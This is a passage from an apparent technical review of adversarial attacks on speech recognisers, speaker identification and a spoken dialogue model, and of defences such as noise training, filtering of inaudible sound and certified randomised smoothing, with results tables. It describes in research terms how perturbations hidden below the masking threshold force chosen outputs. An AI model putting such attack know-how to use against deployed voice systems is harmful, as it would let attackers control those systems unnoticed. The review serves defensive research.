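Dapello and colleagues used 32 gradient steps to push each network towards any wrong word. As they allowed larger perturbations, the standard network lost accuracy fastest. The noisy network was only slightly less accurate under attack than the adversarially trained one. The networks ranked in the same order when they limited the perturbation's Euclidean length, although adversarial training had used only the maximum norm.

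The noisy and standard networks each took about 18 hours to train on eight graphics cards. Adversarial training took 114 hours, about six times as long, as expected with five attack steps for each ordinary training step.

Dapello and colleagues tried five noise levels. The best had a standard deviation of 0.125, nearly as large as the average value in the cochleagram. Less noise left the network easier to attack, and more noise made it worse at recognising the words.

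Random noise can make a defence look stronger than it is by giving the attacker unreliable gradients. To counter this, Dapello and colleagues averaged eight gradients at each step of the attack, and found that averaging more did not help the attack. When they switched the noise off after training, the network became less robust but was still much harder to attack than the standard one, so training with noise had changed the network itself. All three versions had trained with background sounds mixed into the waveform, sometimes louder than the speech, but this alone did not protect the standard network.

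### What the internal responses showed

To see how the defences worked, Dapello and colleagues made 50 perturbed versions of each of 100 clips and recorded the responses in every layer. A layer's responses to the versions of one clip form a cloud of points. The team measured each layer's capacity, the number of clouds per dimension that a flat boundary can usually separate when each cloud is randomly assigned to one of two sides. Capacity is highest, at 2, when every cloud is a single point, and falls as the clouds widen or become tangled.

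In image networks, the clouds grew wider from layer to layer in the standard network, but adversarial training kept them at about the same width, so a small change to the image stayed small. With its noise turned off, the noisy speech network resembled the adversarially trained image network.

With the noise on, the noisy speech network gave a new response each time it processed the same clip, even an unperturbed one. Capacity for clean clips therefore dropped from 2 to 0.10 where the noise entered, then recovered to 0.81 just before the final classification. Adversarial perturbations hardly reduced capacity any further.

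Dapello and colleagues propose that the noise works by hiding small perturbations. If a perturbation shifts a response by m in one direction, and the noise in that direction has standard deviation s, the best possible test for telling clean responses from perturbed ones is wrong with probability Φ(−m/(2s)). This is 31% when m equals s, compared with 50% for guessing, and 2% when m is four times s.

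Dapello and colleagues trained a linear classifier to make this distinction for ten clips. The distinction became harder to make as the perturbations shrank, as the explanation predicts. More noise also increased the overlap, but it made the clouds for different words overlap too, so a middle level of noise worked best.

These measurements explain the benefit of noise well, but they do not locate the network's own boundary, because capacity describes how easily some flat boundary could separate the clouds. The clouds also came from single-step attacks, which are weaker than the attacks used to measure accuracy.

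### Noise shaped like the attack

In *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) added noise only during training to defend a spoken dialogue model that listens and speaks at the same time. The model's codec turns incoming sound into lists of numbers and rounds each list to entries in a fixed codebook. They added noise to these numbers before the rounding, with more noise in the directions where ordinary speech varies most. They also added noise to the waveform, shaped to the masking threshold below which listeners should not hear it. A penalty discouraged the model from responding differently to clean and noisy input.

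They then ran white-box attacks that kept the perturbation at or below the masking threshold and tried to force a chosen response:

| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Speech quality score | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92% | 3.91 | 1 |
| Plain Gaussian noise | 42% | 3.78 | – |
| Adversarial training | 19% | 3.70 | 3.4 |
| Shaped noise and penalty | 8% | 3.82 | 1.4 |

Noise worked better than adversarial training here, whereas Dapello and colleagues found the reverse. The shape of the noise explains part of the difference. The attack's success rate rose to 14% when the noise before the rounding was equally strong in every direction, and to 15% without the waveform noise.

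Adversarial training protects much less against resynthesised speech, as the vocoder attack on Whisper showed. Shamsaie and Modarressi tested only added perturbations and an adversarial sound played before the request.

### Removing what people do not hear

Many recognisers use parts of a recording that listeners cannot hear, so an attacker can hide a perturbation there. *Dompteur* removes these parts before Kaldi transcribes the recording. One filter keeps only frequencies between 200 and 7,000 Hz. A second uses a hearing model to delete any component below the threshold of audibility, and developers can raise that threshold to delete more.

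The attacker in this test knew about both filters and tried to turn 50 recordings into "send secret financial report". The last column gives the average segmental signal-to-noise ratio of the successful attacks, where a negative value means the perturbation was stronger than the speech:

| Threshold raised by | Successful attacks | Speech relative to perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Kaldi | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
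| 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| 9 dB | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| 14 dB | 0 of 50 | – |

The paper's main result is that perturbations had to be 21 dB stronger than in the ordinary attack, or 24 dB stronger than in an attack designed to hide beneath the speech. Both figures come from the 12 dB setting, where only two attacks succeeded. At 6 dB, where nearly all of them succeeded, the perturbations were about 10 dB stronger than in the ordinary attack.

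Removing only the sound that the hearing model classes as inaudible made the attack just 2.4 dB louder. Most of the protection therefore came from also removing sound that people can hear. The word error rate on clean speech was 5.9% for unmodified Kaldi, 6.1% at the 0 dB setting and 7.8% at 14 dB. The failures at 14 dB do not rule out a successful attack, particularly since the attacker computed gradients as if the filter's choice of what to delete were fixed.

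Even so, listeners in a 355-person test could easily tell the adversarial recordings made against the filtered recogniser from clean ones. An attacker could still control the recogniser at moderate settings, but would struggle to do so unnoticed.

Restricting the frequency range had much less effect. With the hearing filter off, narrowing the range from 300–7,000 Hz to 300–3,000 Hz reduced successful attacks from 18 to 11 out of 20, but the successful perturbations were hardly any louder. The attacker put more of the perturbation into the remaining frequencies.

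### Keeping slowly changing features

Perturbations often contain a lot of high-frequency sound. For example, those in *Learning to fool the speaker recognition* (2020) were strongest between 7 and 8 kHz. In *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features* (2021), Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer tried to remove such fast-changing sound from recordings of spoken digits.

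Their method takes each pair of neighbouring samples, x₀ and x₁, and adds their squares and their product. It rescales these five quantities to have equal variance and no correlation, then keeps the combination that changes most slowly over time. They tested this alone and with a low-pass filter that removes sound above about 7 kHz. The error rates under attack compare the transcript with the attacker's digits, so a higher rate means a less successful attack:

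| Processing | Word error, clean speech | Error against attacker's target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79% | 10% |
| Low-pass filter | 0.80% | 44% |
| Slow features | 2.28% | 44% |
| Both | 2.21% | 94% |

The low-pass filter alone barely reduced accuracy, while using both methods nearly tripled the errors on clean speech. But the attacks did not account for the processing, and the paper leaves adaptive attacks to future work. The results therefore show that filtering disrupted these perturbations, much as MP3 compression disrupted earlier ones, but they do not show that the boundary had moved. In *Dompteur*, the attacker did account for the filter and adapted to narrower frequency ranges without making the perturbation much louder.

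### Proving that the boundary is far enough away

All these tests depend on how good the attack is. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by giving a proof that holds for every attack within a certain size. It makes many copies of a recording, adds Gaussian noise to each, and returns the label that the model gives most often. Suppose there are two labels, the noise has standard deviation s, and the model gives the correct label to a noisy copy with probability p, which is more than one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) prove in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

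R = s Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ.

The proof looks for the classifier that a given perturbation δ would harm most, among all those with the same p. This classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. By the survival formula Φ(m/s) given earlier, the boundary must lie sΦ⁻¹(p) from the recording. Adding δ reduces the probability of the correct label to

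Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/s),

which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than R. Any other classifier does at least as well, however its boundary bends. For a linear classifier, R is exactly the boundary distance.

With s = 0.01 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 0.023. Spread over one second of audio at 16 kHz, this is a change of 0.00018 per sample, or about −75 dB relative to full scale. The noise is at −40 dB, so the guarantee covers only perturbations at least 35 dB weaker than the noise the model has to tolerate. This gap again comes from the factor of √d in the first section.

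Developers cannot measure p exactly, so they calculate a lower limit from a sample of noisy copies. If all 10,000 copies get the same label, developers can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9993, which makes R about 3.2s. Using 100,000 copies would raise R only to 3.8s.

### Certificates for commands, voices and transcripts

This sampling limit strongly affects the results for spoken commands. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, tested a twelve-label command classifier with 10,000 noisy copies per recording. At the highest noise level, 92% of recordings had the correct label and a positive certified distance. The median certified distance corresponded to a perturbation 66 dB below the speech. This is the largest distance that 10,000 copies can certify at that noise level, so the model must have given every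 copy of a typical recording the same label. Accuracy barely changed as the noise increased eightfold, which suggests that louder noise could have certified a larger distance.

Park and colleagues warn that certificates for different representations are not comparable. For environmental sounds, adding noise to spectral features certified 68% of recordings, while adding it to the waveform certified 66%. However, the 68% figure applies to changes in the features, so it does not directly measure how much an attacker must change the waveform.

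Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, extended smoothing to speaker identification. They average the embeddings of the noisy copies and compare this average g with the stored embeddings c₁ and c₂ of the two closest speakers. The certified distance is sΦ⁻¹(φ), where

φ = 1/2 + g·(c₁ − c₂) / (2‖c₁ − c₂‖₂).

Even if g matches c₁ perfectly and c₂ is at right angles to it, φ is only 0.85 and the distance is about 1.05s. This helps explain why the certified distances plotted in the paper reach only about 0.01. The method needs two competing speakers, so it does not apply to speaker verification.

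For speech recognisers, voting on whole transcripts is impractical. Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produced 100 different transcripts. They instead aligned the transcripts of 16 copies and voted on each word. They also trained DeepSpeech2 on noisy speech and tested it with a targeted attack that averaged gradients over the noise:

| Defence | Word error, clean speech | Speech relative to perturbation |
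|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 16 dB |
| Smoothing, s = 0.01 | 11% | 14 dB |
| Smoothing, s = 0.02 | 14% | 8 dB |

The attack still produced most of the target words, but its perturbation had to be 13 to 19 dB louder, roughly as strong as the noise the defence added. When the smoothed model had not been trained on noisy speech, the attack needed even louder perturbations, but the clean error rate rose to between 17% and 31%.

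Olivier and Raj also prove a guarantee for transcripts. If the word error rate on a noisy copy of a recording is below a chosen limit with probability p, it will still be below that limit more than half the time after any perturbation shorter than sΦ⁻¹(p) is added to the recording. They did not compute this guarantee for their recognisers because it takes thousands of runs per recording.

### From the proved distance to the attacks

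The distances that developers can prove are far smaller than those that attacks reach. The comparison below assumes a typical sample value of 0.1 for commands and voices, and three-second clips for voices. The recogniser's guarantee is a calculation for a five-second recording with s = 0.01 and p = 0.99:

| Task | Proved distance | Size of perturbation in attacks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | 66 dB below speech | 42 dB below speech | 24 dB |
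| Speaker identification | about 67 dB below speech | 57 dB below speech | about 10 dB |
| DeepSpeech2 with smoothing | 52 to 56 dB below speech | 14 dB below speech | about 40 dB |
| Spoken dialogue | about 26 dB below masking threshold | at masking threshold | about 26 dB |

The attacks in the first two rows targeted other models, which had no smoothing. The command attack is Vadillo and Santana's universal perturbation, and a perturbation made for a single recording would be smaller. The speaker figure is the quietest result in *Learning to fool the speaker recognition*, whose attack caused errors on 99% of recordings. An attack on the smoothed models would probably need more distortion, so the gap for these two tasks could be wider.

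The recogniser row compares a guarantee and an attack for the same noise level, but the attack had to produce a target sentence. The gap would still be large for untargeted attacks, which caused complete failure at 10 to 15 dB. In the dialogue row, 92% of attacks at the masking threshold failed against the trained model, but Shamsaie and Modarressi computed the guarantee for a separate version that votes over 1,000 noisy copies. They converted the guarantee to a waveform distance using an estimate of the encoder's sensitivity, so the −26 dB figure is not proved.

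Louder noise would narrow the gap, but guaranteeing the answer against every perturbation 32 dB below a one-second recording would require noise as strong as the speech, even if all 10,000 copies got the same label. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no better guarantee is possible without knowing more about the model than p, such as the shape of its boundary.

These guarantees cover only perturbations of limited Euclidean length. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), which covers speaker recognition, found that smoothing also worked well against attacks limited by the maximum norm, but provided no certificate for them. A small change in pitch or timing can move the waveform far outside the certified distance. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (2026) notes that existing certificates generally don't cover speech from neural generators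 either, so they offer no guarantee against the retrained vocoders and reworded sentences that fooled detectors of synthetic speech.
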